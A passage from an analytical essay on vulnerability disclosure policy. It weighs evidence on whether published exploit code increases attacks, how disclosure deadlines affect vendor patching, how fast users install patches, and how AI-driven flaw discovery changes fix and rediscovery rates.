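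The third version of EPSS drew on a much larger set of flaws and predicted attacks over the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that published exploit code contributed more to its predictions than any other class of information. During the test month, attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of the flaws in Metasploit. But only 14.9% of all the flaws attacked that month were in Metasploit, so attackers had plenty of sources besides it.

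The model can use published exploit code to predict attacks whether or not the code causes them. But the 2019 paper also suggested using the model to estimate how much releasing a proof of concept would raise the chance of attack, and that is valid only if the code itself makes attacks more likely.

### Why a correlation overstates the effect

Exploit writers and attackers tend to want the same flaws: easy ones, in widely used software, that give control of the machine. This overlap alone could make flaws with public exploit code more likely to be attacked, as an extreme example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 flaws out of 10,000 are attractive. Attackers use 30% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the others, whether or not exploit code is public. Researchers publish code for 50% of the attractive flaws and 5% of the others.

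Of the 950 flaws with code, attackers use about 155. Of the 9,050 without, they use about 235.

| | Attacked, with public code | Attacked, without |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example, code has no effect | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues' 2019 data | 16.5% | 2.4% |

The invented numbers are only an illustration, and it would be odd if real attackers ignored free exploit code. But the raw gap can't rule out that they do, and the adjusted gap can only if vendor, type and references capture most of what makes a flaw attractive to attackers.

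There is decent evidence that exploit writers favor certain types of flaw. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports public code for 43.8% of code-injection flaws, which often let an attacker take over a machine, but for only 10.3% of out-of-bounds reads, whose consequences are less certain. It attributes the difference partly to ease of exploitation and impact, which presumably appeal to attackers too. Householder and colleagues also found that some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get exploit code.

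The sensors add a second bias in the same direction. Cyentia points out that detection rules are easier to write with exploit code as a template, so sensors are better at spotting attacks on flaws with public code. Attacks that use a private exploit for a flaw nobody has written about may never appear in the data.

Published exploit code doesn't always lead to attacks, and Apple is a useful example. In Cyentia's data for 2017 to 2020, Apple had the second-highest share of flaws with public code among the major vendors. In the 2019 EPSS data, attackers used only 0.8% of Apple's flaws, against 3.7% overall. The periods overlap only partly, but the contrast suggests that public code doesn't help attackers much when a product is hard or unrewarding to attack.

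### Attacks before and after the code

Following the same flaws over time avoids some of these problems. The main attempts come from Cyentia's series, which Kenna Security commissioned and supplied with data. Kenna sold software that tells companies which flaws to fix first, so it had some interest in showing that exploit code is a warning sign. The series is not independent of EPSS, since staff of both companies co-wrote the 2019 EPSS paper. The series and EPSS also both used attack records from the security company Fortinet.

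The first volume measured the timing of attacks relative to the day exploit code became public. Sensors first detected attacks on only four flaws before that day, and on five times as many in the following month. The daily number of attacks rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Cyentia warned that new detection rules could explain the jump in first detections.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used, and examines whether it matters if exploit code comes out before the patch. Where there was code, it came before the patch 24% of the time. When it did, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier relative to the patch. But in 21% of cases the first recorded attack came before the code, so those attackers could hardly have been waiting for it. Cyentia acknowledged that it still had to account for other differences between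 the two groups that might explain the gap.

A year later, the Cyentia Institute dropped much of this caution in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). The report used data from nearly 500 organizations and almost 60,000 flaws, reported a shift of 98 days, and declared, "We ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift." Cyentia had tested two, that early code speeds up repairs and that it speeds up detection, but not whether attackers simply preferred the flaws that got early code.

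Another problem with the measurement is that Cyentia counted days from the patch. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, and for both, someone posts exploit code on day 30 and attacks begin on day 60. The first flaw's patch is ready on day 0, before the code, so attacks begin 60 days after the patch. The second flaw's patch isn't ready until day 50, after the code, so attacks begin 10 days after the patch. Attacks look 50 days earlier where code preceded the patch, although they began on the same day. Slow patches do endanger users, but that danger comes from the vendor rather than the exploit code.

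Cyentia's test of the detection hypothesis is partly convincing. Detection rules came out later for flaws with early exploit code, so earlier rules can't explain the earlier attacks. Cyentia also found that less than 0.2% of attack activity fell on the day a rule came into use, and took this as a sign that the rules hadn't uncovered many attacks already under way. This argument is weaker because one day is only 0.14% of a two-year period, so steady attacks that had been going on all along could produce a figure that low.

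Among flaws that attackers used, the third with public code drew nearly 15 times as much detected activity as the others and affected six times as many organizations. Cyentia tried to make the comparison fairer by looking only at flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, and the activity ratio rose to nearly 30. These flaws could still differ in other ways that matter to attackers, such as how common the software is and how easy the flaw is to exploit. Volume 6 found only a very weak link between how widely people use a product and how often attackers target it, so popularity may matter less than one would expect. A few flaws can also account for most of such totals. Volume 6 reported that, for three-quarters of the exploited flaws, fewer than one organization in 11,000 saw attacks on any given flaw, while about 6% of the flaws reached at least one organization in 100.

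### What defenders do with the code

Security teams use public exploits to check whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether a patch worked. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) proposes a way to generate exploits automatically. Its main argument for doing so is that a working exploit convinces people who can't judge a technical report, such as an operator's managers. It also argues that exploits guard against false alarms, because an attack that works only in theory will fail when someone runs it. These arguments are sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how often an exploit changes a manager's mind.

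In a rough test in Volume 7, companies took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. If early code alarmed companies into acting, the first figure should have been lower. But the clock started when the flaw became public, and companies can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, so the delay may again reflect slow vendors. The figures don't support the idea that early code speeds up repairs, and they don't show whether code persuades people who already have a patch to install it.

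The clearest measured use of public exploit code is in deciding which flaws to fix first. The typical company fixes only about 15% of its open flaws in a month, according to research that Jacobs and colleagues cite. In their test month, attackers tried to exploit about 60% of the flaws with exploit code in Metasploit, compared with about 6% of flaws with a severity score of 9.1 or more out of 10. Some of this benefit is circular, because being in Metasploit is part of the reason to fix a flaw quickly.

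Exploit code also helps people write detection rules. Shoaib and colleagues examined 45 flaws, 37 of which eventually got a published rule for spotting attacks in ordinary system logs. For 33 of those 37, exploit code was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. Until the rule came out, attackers had a working tool and most defenders had no ready-made way to detect its use.

To close that gap, Shoaib and colleagues built Encore, a program that turns a public exploit into detection rules without running it. The hardest part was building a table that links software commands to the traces they leave in logs, which took one person about nine days. They tested the rules on recordings of attacks made with different exploit code, and the rules caught the attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 12 of these, a rule identified the exploit itself, and rules of this kind raised no false alarms on 27,081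 harmless requests. For the other 31, a rule could only flag suspicious traffic for an analyst to check.

Written descriptions alone would have helped defenders less. Encore's rules contained 136 specific values, such as file names and addresses, and the public descriptions of the flaws mentioned only five. This supports publishing code as well as a notice, but the details left out of the descriptions are presumably useful to attackers too. The experiment used recorded logs, and a rule that spots an attack doesn't necessarily stop it, so we don't know how many break-ins such rules would prevent.

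### How much of the increase comes from publication

Published code cannot account for most of the flaws that attackers use. In the 2019 EPSS data, about 60% of the attacked flaws had no code in Exploit-DB, and in Volume 7 about 65% had none in any source Kenna checked. Even if attackers used all the remaining flaws only because someone had published code, publication would explain just 35% to 40% of the attacked flaws. The same calculation for Cyentia's first volume, which goes back to 1999, gives up to two-thirds, but people have had more time to publish code for older flaws that played no part in the original attacks. The true share must be well below these limits, since attackers used some flaws before the code came out and would have wanted to use many others anyway.

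Publication probably adds a good deal to the number of attacks and much less to the number of flaws that attackers use, though nobody has a reliable figure for either. If the 15-to-1 ratio is right, flaws with public code drew roughly nine-tenths of all detected activity. If they would otherwise have drawn only as much as flaws without code, publication would be responsible for more than 80% of the total. That is also a ceiling, and an unrealistic one, because it assumes that attackers found the two groups equally attractive. But public code makes attacks easy to copy, and attackers who scan the whole internet with ready-made tools can produce enormous counts.

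The count of extra attacks probably overstates their harm. The sensors record attempts whether or not the target has the flaw, and they can't distinguish an attacker from a security company using the same code to look for vulnerable machines. Jacobs and colleagues believed that such harmless traffic was a small part of the total, but they could not estimate it.

Timing seems to be the most practical question. Exploit code released before a patch gives attackers a tool when users have the fewest ways to protect themselves, and Volume 7 found no offsetting gain in detection or repair. Code released later still lets defenders test their systems and write detection rules, and by then many have a patch. For this reason, Cyentia recommended leaving more time between the patch and the release of exploit code, and praised the 30-day delay that Project Zero had recently introduced.

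All of these attack counts end by 2022, before AI could write many exploits. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that generates exploits from patches. It also reports that when a flaw's record links to a fix on GitHub, the fix was public before the announcement 97.1% of the time, by a median of 18 days. If attackers can use a model to write the exploit during that interval, publishing one later saves them less work, and the old figures will overstate the effect of publication. AI could also make the effect easier to measure. A program that writes exploits for every flaw it can, whether or not the flaw is attractive, would largely remove the selection problem. Researchers could then compare attacks on flaws whose code came out at different times.

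## Whether publicity brings patches sooner, and whether users install them in time

Publishing a flaw leads to more attacks, but Schneier thought it worthwhile because publicity forced vendors to act. The benefit outweighs the extra attacks if vendors release patches sooner than they would have if the flaw had stayed secret, and users install them before attackers exploit the flaw. The evidence that vendors release patches sooner is fairly good, but the evidence on whether users install them in time is much less encouraging.

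### What publication does to vendors

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested Schneier's claim in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They studied flaws from the early 2000s, combining records from CERT/CC, which tells vendors about a flaw privately before publishing it, with records from SecurityFocus, whose mailing list often published flaws as soon as someone found them.

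They estimated each vendor's hazard rate, the chance that it releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't done so already. This method can use flaws that a vendor never patched, because every day without a patch is also information. Publication multiplied the daily chance by nearly 2.5. If S is the share of secret flaws that would still lack a patch after some number of days, then

share of published flaws still without a patch = S^2.5.

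By the time vendors had patched half of the secret flaws, they would have patched about 82% of the published ones. If a vendor had a constant 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, publishing the flaw would cut the median wait for a patch from 69 days to 28.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed more slowly. The second finding suggests that a warning from a body vendors take seriously speeds up patching more than publicity alone. The 2.5 figure may be too high or too low. Publication looks less effective than it is when researchers publish because a vendor is slow to patch, and more effective when they publish because a patch is nearly ready.

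Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, but part of that lead may depend on where the clock stops. An open-source fix often sits in public code for weeks before users can install it. Schoen (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, split the fix times of three open-source browser projects into the two stages:

| Browser | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
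|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Firefox | 17 days | 21 days | 38 days |
| WebKit (Apple's browser engine) | 12 days | 61 days | 73 days |

Across all 75 bugs, the developers took an average of nine days to publish a fix and another 37 to ship it. Firefox's developers held back their security fixes to shorten the time between publishing and shipping, which partly explains why they look slow to publish.

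### A deadline with publication behind it

For more than a decade before Project Zero began in 2014, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page that has since been updated. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero then set a 90-day disclosure limit. Of the 2,131 flaws it had recorded under that limit by July 2025, it published only 95 before users could get a patch. The other 95.5% include some that vendors fixed during a 14-day grace period.

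Vendors improved in other ways over those years, so the deadline can't account for all of the improvement. Project Zero made a more convincing comparison within one product, where the vendor's response to bugs became 40% faster over seven years.

Schoen's figures show the average fix time falling further, from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, but this overstates the improvement. Most of the fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29, and Schoen warned that this may only reflect researchers choosing different targets. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux, weighted by their 2019 bug counts, the average fell only from 68 days to 62.

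Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 fixed reports from 2026 by November 3, with a median fix time of 42 days. That median understates how long fixes take because it excludes reports still waiting, which are more likely to be the slow ones. Among the 46 reports made by August 5, which had all had at least 90 days to be fixed, vendors had fixed 37 in time, and the median wait was about 70 days. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Android and Pixel phones, which are Google's own products.

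Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. A deadline can therefore shorten the wait for one flaw's patch by lengthening it for another's, and the second flaw may be more dangerous. Project Zero argues that other researchers should set deadlines too, so that vendors go back to ranking bugs by their impact. But if every report has a deadline, no report gains priority by having one, and the average wait falls only if the vendor hires more people or works faster.

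### Separating the deadline from the publication

A deadline puts pressure on vendors only if publication follows it, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of publication. A trial in 2020 helps to separate them. Until then, Project Zero had published details when the vendor fixed the flaw, or on day 90 at the latest. Willis (2020) announced that for a year Project Zero would publish on day 90 however early the fix came. A vendor that patched on day 20 would give its users 70 days to install the patch before the details appeared, and one that patched on day 90 would give them none. Project Zero expected vendors who worried about details appearing too soon after a patch to patch faster.

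Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long vendors took to patch, and Project Zero moved to publishing details 30 days after the fix. Its threat to publish unpatched flaws on day 90 stayed the same throughout. Changing when it published details of patched flaws had little visible effect on vendors.

The trial had no comparison group, and Schoen's later figures make it harder to interpret because the largest yearly fall, from 67 days to 54, came in 2020. Apple became eight days faster that year and Microsoft two days slower. The 2020 sample had 87 bugs, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

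The automated tester syzbot immediately publishes the bugs it finds in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and sets no deadline for fixing them. Developers fixed 26% of its 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST and two universities. Schoen's data include 25 Linux bugs that Project Zero reported privately and developers eventually fixed, 24 of them within the 90-day limit. Many of syzbot's reports describe crashes of little use to an attacker, so the gap overstates the effect of a deadline. Still, syzbot's record shows that developers can leave many public reports unfixed for more than 90 days.

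Vendors also seem to use the time they are given. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The vendor in the earlier worked example behaved similarly, patching on the last permitted day. Vendors patch sooner under Project Zero's shorter limit, although the two programs report flaws in different products.

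These records favor giving vendors a private deadline and reliably publishing the flaw if they miss it. This seems to provide much of the benefit Schneier wanted without publishing most flaws early. The 2010 study shows that publication itself also speeds vendors up, which matters most for those that ignore deadlines.

Project Zero argues that publishing these few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. It says its reports usually cover one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone able to build the rest could have built an attack without the report. This argument was reasonable when few people had the skill to build the rest, but it is weaker now that AI models can do some of the work.

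### The gap between one company's fix and another's

A phone maker often has to wait for a chip maker's fix, then build it into its own update. Willis (2025) calls the delay between the fix and the update the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce the affected vendor and product, along with the date the deadline would expire, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Companies that depend on the product would then know to ask for the fix.

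Willis said the announcements would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details. That may be less true when searching for flaws takes little effort. On November 3, 2026, the public list included more than 20 open reports about Apple's image-decoding software, which gives attackers a fair hint about where to have a model search.

It is unclear whether the announcements have shortened the gap. Project Zero also records when the first user's device received each fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixes in 2026. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* has one of the few useful entries. Samsung fixed an image-decoding flaw on October 7, 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it on October 28. Phones were therefore still exposed for three weeks after the vendor recorded the flaw as fixed.

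### How fast users install patches

Publicity might also help by alarming users into installing patches. Rescorla (2003), in *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, tested this on a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic. After the flaw was announced in July 2002, Rescorla identified a set of vulnerable servers and probed them repeatedly. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two-thirds were still vulnerable. A worm began exploiting the flaw that September.

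More recent measurements, which Lbath and colleagues collected from other researchers, are better in places but not by much. In large organizations, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, programs that updated themselves silently had patched half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days where users had to act. If owners patch a constant share of the remaining machines each day, those two speeds leave the following shares exposed:

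| Days after the patch | Silent updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

At a constant rate, even the manual group would reach 90% in about 136 days, faster than many of those large organizations do. Real curves probably have a longer tail, because some machines never get an update.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about withholding details after a patch appears. By the table's figures, roughly half of installations would be patched within Anthropic's 30-day delay. How much that delay helps depends on how many attackers need the details, since skilled ones can work out the vulnerability from the patch.

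Warnings don't seem to be enough to close the gap between a patch's release and its installation. According to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, cited by Lbath and colleagues, organizations had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. These flaws are among the best publicized, and they appear on an official list of flaws to fix first. An organization that patched 95 of its 100 machines would not count as having fully remediated a flaw, so the figure understates how many machines were safe.

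Some administrators put off updates for fear of breaking a working system, though that fear may be exaggerated for routine updates. In one study of automated security updates offered to software projects, developers accepted 65% of the updates, and only 3% broke the build. Automating updates has a measured benefit, but nobody has shown a comparable gain from more prominent announcements.

### Are attackers getting faster?

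Two widely quoted statistics seem to conflict. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures the average time from a patch to the first attack it observes. Lbath and colleagues report that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which means that the first attack now comes, on average, a week before the patch. But the security firm VulnCheck finds no trend in the share of attacked flaws that attackers had already used by the day of disclosure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's figure for 2025 as 28.96% of 884 flaws.

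Both can be right, because an average can change a great deal while a share stays still. Here is an example with invented numbers for ten attacked flaws, all patched on the day they became public:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Three flaws attacked before publication | 10 days before | 40 days before |
| Seven flaws attacked after publication | 95 days after | 7 days after |
| Average | 63.5 days after | 7.1 days before |
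| Share attacked by publication day | 30% | 30% |

In the later year the average is negative, but seven of the ten flaws had not yet been exploited on the day they became public. Attackers had become much quicker at using published flaws, and zero-days had been exploited for longer before anyone noticed. Neither change would affect VulnCheck's share.

The two companies also measure from different events, Mandiant from the patch and VulnCheck from public disclosure. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0, attackers use it on day 5 and the vendor patches it on day 20. Mandiant would record −15 days, while VulnCheck wouldn't count the flaw as attacked by disclosure. A slow vendor can therefore lower Mandiant's average even if attackers work no faster.

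Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's public record to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24% to 30% of the entries were listed on or before the day of the record. This agrees with VulnCheck's findings, but it couldn't have shown much of the decline Mandiant reported, even if that decline was real. The data begin in 2022, when most of the decline may already have happened, and the median excludes flaws listed more than 90 days after their record, which made the old average so long. Flaws are also listed after they are first attacked, sometimes long after.

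The steepest part of Mandiant's decline came before models were finding flaws in real software, so AI did not cause it. Public exploit code arrived later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues think either defenders have kept pace with a larger number of flaws, or attackers aren't yet using AI at scale or in ways that the lists record. The data fit both explanations.

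The dispute matters less to users than it seems to. On any of these measures, attacks on the flaws attackers care about start within days, when about nine in ten machines are still unpatched. Delivering a patch a month earlier shortens the period in which only zero-day attackers can exploit the flaw, but it does little to reduce the risk in the weeks after release unless users also install patches faster.

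### When findings outrun repairs

The companies Schneier described could fix their flaws but chose not to. Public pressure works on vendors like that, but it may have much less effect on developers who already have more reports than they can handle.

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new public vulnerability records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October had almost four times as many as January. Only 2% to 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder. Most records don't name any tool, so the true share is higher, but nobody knows by how much. Despite the increase in records, the time from report to fix barely changed.

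That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure counts only flaws that someone fixed. If developers fix 100 of 100 reports in a median of 100 days, and the next year fix 100 of 400 reports at the same speed, the median stays the same while 300 flaws stay open. The share fixed is the better guide, and it varies enormously between programs:

| Program | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
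| Big Sleep, Google's AI flaw finder | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into open-source projects | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their targets and in how severe and how valid their reports are. The reports also differ in age. The Anthropic and Patch the Planet figures are running totals from November 2026 that include recent reports, while Project Zero's rate had months or years to reach 93%. Still, the programs that send maintainers a few well-chosen reports have much higher fix rates than those that send thousands, and low fix rates are older than AI, as syzbot's 26% shows.

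Companies that search their own code seem to be doing much better. In 2026, the number of vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while the number issued by outside parties rose 1.6 times. Three vendors also shipped many times more fixes than before. They could assign staff to the work, which a volunteer project usually can't.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* explains why cheap discovery doesn't produce cheap fixes. By "bugonomics" Pesoli and colleagues mean the costs and incentives of finding, proving and repairing flaws. In their accounting,

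cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing a fix + review and release) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real vulnerabilities).

AI has sharply cut the first cost, that of finding candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on one Mythos campaign that produced "several dozen" findings, which Pesoli and colleagues put at no more than $417 to $833 each. The other costs depend mostly on people. When Claude Opus 4.6 examined Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22, about one in five, were vulnerabilities. If an expert charging $100 to $250 an hour took between half an hour and two hours to check each report, the checking alone would cost $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. These figures are illustrative, and some of the other 90 reports may have described real bugs that weren't security flaws. But even if finding candidates became free, most of the total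 cost could remain.

Maintainers do much of the work after a flaw is found, often unpaid and in the evenings. Adding a deadline to a bulk report puts them at risk of public blame without giving them more time. Suppose a project can fix 20 flaws a month and receives 60, each with a 90-day limit. Forty a month will eventually become public without a patch. If the maintainers respond by working 50% more, 30 a month still will. If instead each report came with a tested patch that took a third as long to review as a flaw now takes to fix, the project could handle all 60.

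There is some evidence for the second approach. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches that one program sent them, although the program may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws. Pesoli and colleagues want organizations that depend on open-source software to pay for checking and candidate patches before they report anything. An article summarized in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends sustained investment in automated repair. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, wants vendors to treat every critical bug as an emergency as soon as the report arrives. That is good advice for a company with staff on call, but a project that gets several such reports a day still has to choose which to handle first.

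Some maintainers have instead concluded that secrecy takes too much work. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote on a security mailing list in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (Stanley 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The projects already limited secrecy to 90 days. Stanley was tempted to assume that any flaw a researcher had found with a language model would be easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat bugs found that way as public.

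Open handling lets more people help and saves the labor of keeping secrets, which is a new argument for early publication that doesn't depend on shaming anyone. It also reveals the flaw to attackers before a patch exists, so it makes sense only if rediscovery is as easy as Stanley supposes or the flaw is minor.

Project Zero plans to cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days and later to 30, which will show how much faster well-staffed vendors can patch. Of the 46 reports from 2026 that had run their full 90 days, vendors fixed 21 within 60 days and 15 within 30. Vendors that work to the deadline should speed up. If they don't, a 60-day limit would make more than half of such reports public before a patch was ready, and a 30-day limit about two-thirds.

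## Whether attackers would get there anyway

Project Zero and Anthropic are cutting their deadlines because they expect somebody else to find the same flaws soon. Advocates of open release argue more broadly that attackers will get the knowledge, or an equivalent model, whatever the finder or developer does. If they are right, publication does little harm. Researchers were debating this for software flaws long before AI models could find any, and one of the first to look for evidence concluded that attackers mostly would not find the same flaws on their own.

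### When reporting a flaw pays

Eric Rescorla, who had measured how slowly administrators patched OpenSSL, questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether anyone should look for flaws at all. He imagined a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a notice and a patch together, and attackers who read the notice break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. If the researcher says nothing, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw, and it does no damage. Alternatively, an attacker finds it and uses it privately with a few associates until a victim detects it, and then the notice, the patch and the public attacks follow anyway.

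Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Reporting it costs the public damage for certain. Silence costs, on average, p times the private and public damage together. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage.

If private attacks do as much damage as public ones, disclosure reduces total damage only when the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway exceeds 50%. Rescorla thought private attacks usually did less damage, because fewer people take part and security researchers soon notice large-scale use of a secret flaw. Some observers at the time estimated that secret flaws leaked after about a month on average. Bilge and Dumitras later found that attacks using the zero-days they could detect lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Private damage may therefore be larger than Rescorla thought, although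 many of those attacks had reached only a handful of computers.

The inequality favors reporting in one respect, because it assumes that every rediscovery is made by an attacker. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, uses a better test of a report's value, the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another honest finder reported it. The inequality also leaves out any pressure that publicity puts on vendors. Rescorla said there was no good data on that pressure, which was true until Arora and colleagues measured it.

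To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If people find 50 of a program's 1,000 flaws during its life, the chance that they find any particular one is 5%. Nobody knows the total number of flaws, but the pace of discovery gives a clue. In a program with few flaws, each repair removes a noticeable share of them, so discoveries should slow down.

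Rescorla looked for a slowdown in the discovery of flaws, both in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and across 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002. Neither of the two standard models of a shrinking supply fit the data for the operating systems. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them, only one of the four groups showed a significant decline. Rescorla inferred that the supply was effectively endless and rediscovery was rare, so reporting a flaw mostly tells attackers about something they would never have found.

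Rescorla's argument rested on finding no pattern in messy data, and he claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. One of the estimates even suggests that rediscovery is common. With all the flaws pooled, the more optimistic curve gave them a half-life of about 2.5 years. If that held for every flaw, people would find about 24% of the remaining ones each year. The true rate is probably lower, because the database contained only flaws that somebody eventually found.

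### Counting rediscoveries

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, objected that Rescorla's database often gave the wrong date for a flaw's introduction, recorded its discovery months late, and did not account for how many people were looking. Ozment dated the flaws in one release of the operating system OpenBSD more carefully and found two models that fitted acceptably. Both implied that people were using up the supply of flaws, but Ozment warned that models with no depletion might fit as well. When Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis in 2006 with more data, depletion began later and went more slowly, but reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code were still declining.

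OpenBSD is a favorable case because its developers are known for auditing their code. Lbath and colleagues cite other work that found no clear depletion in mature software, and treat the question as open.

Ozment's other argument matters more here, because rediscovery can be common even when the supply of flaws is huge. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two researchers each find ten. If they search at random, the second researcher has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw that the first found. If both search only an area containing 50 of the flaws, the chance is 20%. People who share tools and habits and read the same papers probably do look in similar places.

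Ozment examined Microsoft's patch announcements and found that about 8% of the flaws, only 14 in all, had more than one independent finder. The finders had found each one within a fairly short time of each other, so 8% is not a yearly rate. If the typical interval was three months, for instance, the yearly rate would be about 28%. Ozment took the result as support for deadlines that push vendors to patch quickly.

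Two larger estimates came out in 2017. Both studies dealt with a government's decision whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying, the same choice Rescorla's researcher faces. RAND, an American research institute, examined about 200 zero-days that their owners had kept private and estimated that others found under 6% of them a year (5.7%, according to Lbath and colleagues). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used mostly public records of severe bugs and estimated 15% to 20% a year, with the rate approaching 20% in the latest year, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Schneier is the same person who had defended full disclosure.

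The difference has a large effect on Rescorla's inequality if a flaw would otherwise stay secret for years, and very little over a 90-day deadline. Assuming a constant yearly rate, and that every rediscovery is an attacker's:

| Yearly rate | Rediscovered within 90 days | Rediscovered within 5 years | Private damage at which reporting pays, if the secret would last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 25% | 2.9 times public damage |
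| 15% | 3.9% | 56% | 0.8 times |
| 20% | 5.4% | 67% | 0.5 times |

At the RAND rate, Rescorla's skepticism is reasonable unless private attacks are very destructive. At the higher rates, reporting looks sensible even if private attacks do somewhat less damage than public ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of flaws. RAND took flaws that people had found in order to exploit them and measured how often someone else found them too. It suggested that these people may look for different flaws than bug reporters do, which would make overlap rare. Herr and colleagues counted bugs that several people had reported. Reporters often work on the same few popular products, so they should overlap more. Herr told CyberScoop that the team chose severe bugs because the records were better and because intelligence agencies would want such flaws.

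The security company Flashpoint also criticized RAND's dates. The comparison requires the day each party discovered the flaw, but for the second party RAND probably had only the day it was reported to the vendor, or no date at all. Missing or late dates make rediscovery look rarer and slower than it is. The public records have a similar gap, because bug trackers don't include discoveries that attackers keep secret. Neither study measured how often attackers find the flaws that researchers have found, which is the p in Rescorla's inequality.

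### The old rates and the new deadlines

If the 2017 rediscovery rates still held, someone else would find between one in 70 and one in 19 reported flaws before a 90-day deadline expired. That is a weak reason to cut the deadline to 30 days and leave vendors short of time. The yearly rate would have to be about 69% for someone else to find a quarter of reported flaws within 90 days.

AI could plausibly have raised the rediscovery rate that far for some software. Two people pointing the same model at the same code is an extreme case of searching in the same place, and one example is the PHP flaw that Calif and Wiz found independently. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code several times more often in 2026 than before. Flaws that went unnoticed for a decade had a low rediscovery rate by definition, and people are now finding many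 of them within months of each other.

It is still a guess that attackers would find the same bugs anyway, because the evidence consists of a few coincidences and a general rise in reports. Some of that rise comes from companies searching their own new code, which doesn't show that outsiders would have found the same bugs. Vendors tell Anthropic and Project Zero when they already know of a reported bug, so the two organizations could publish the share of their reports that somebody else had made first. That share would be the most useful single number for judging the shorter deadlines.

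If models do find most of the bugs they are capable of finding, Rescorla's other conclusion may not hold either. Some people expect bugs to run out once models have searched the existing code. Each repair would then permanently remove a bug that attackers would have found, which is the benefit Rescorla could not detect. But developers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one missed.

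### Measuring the risk a model adds

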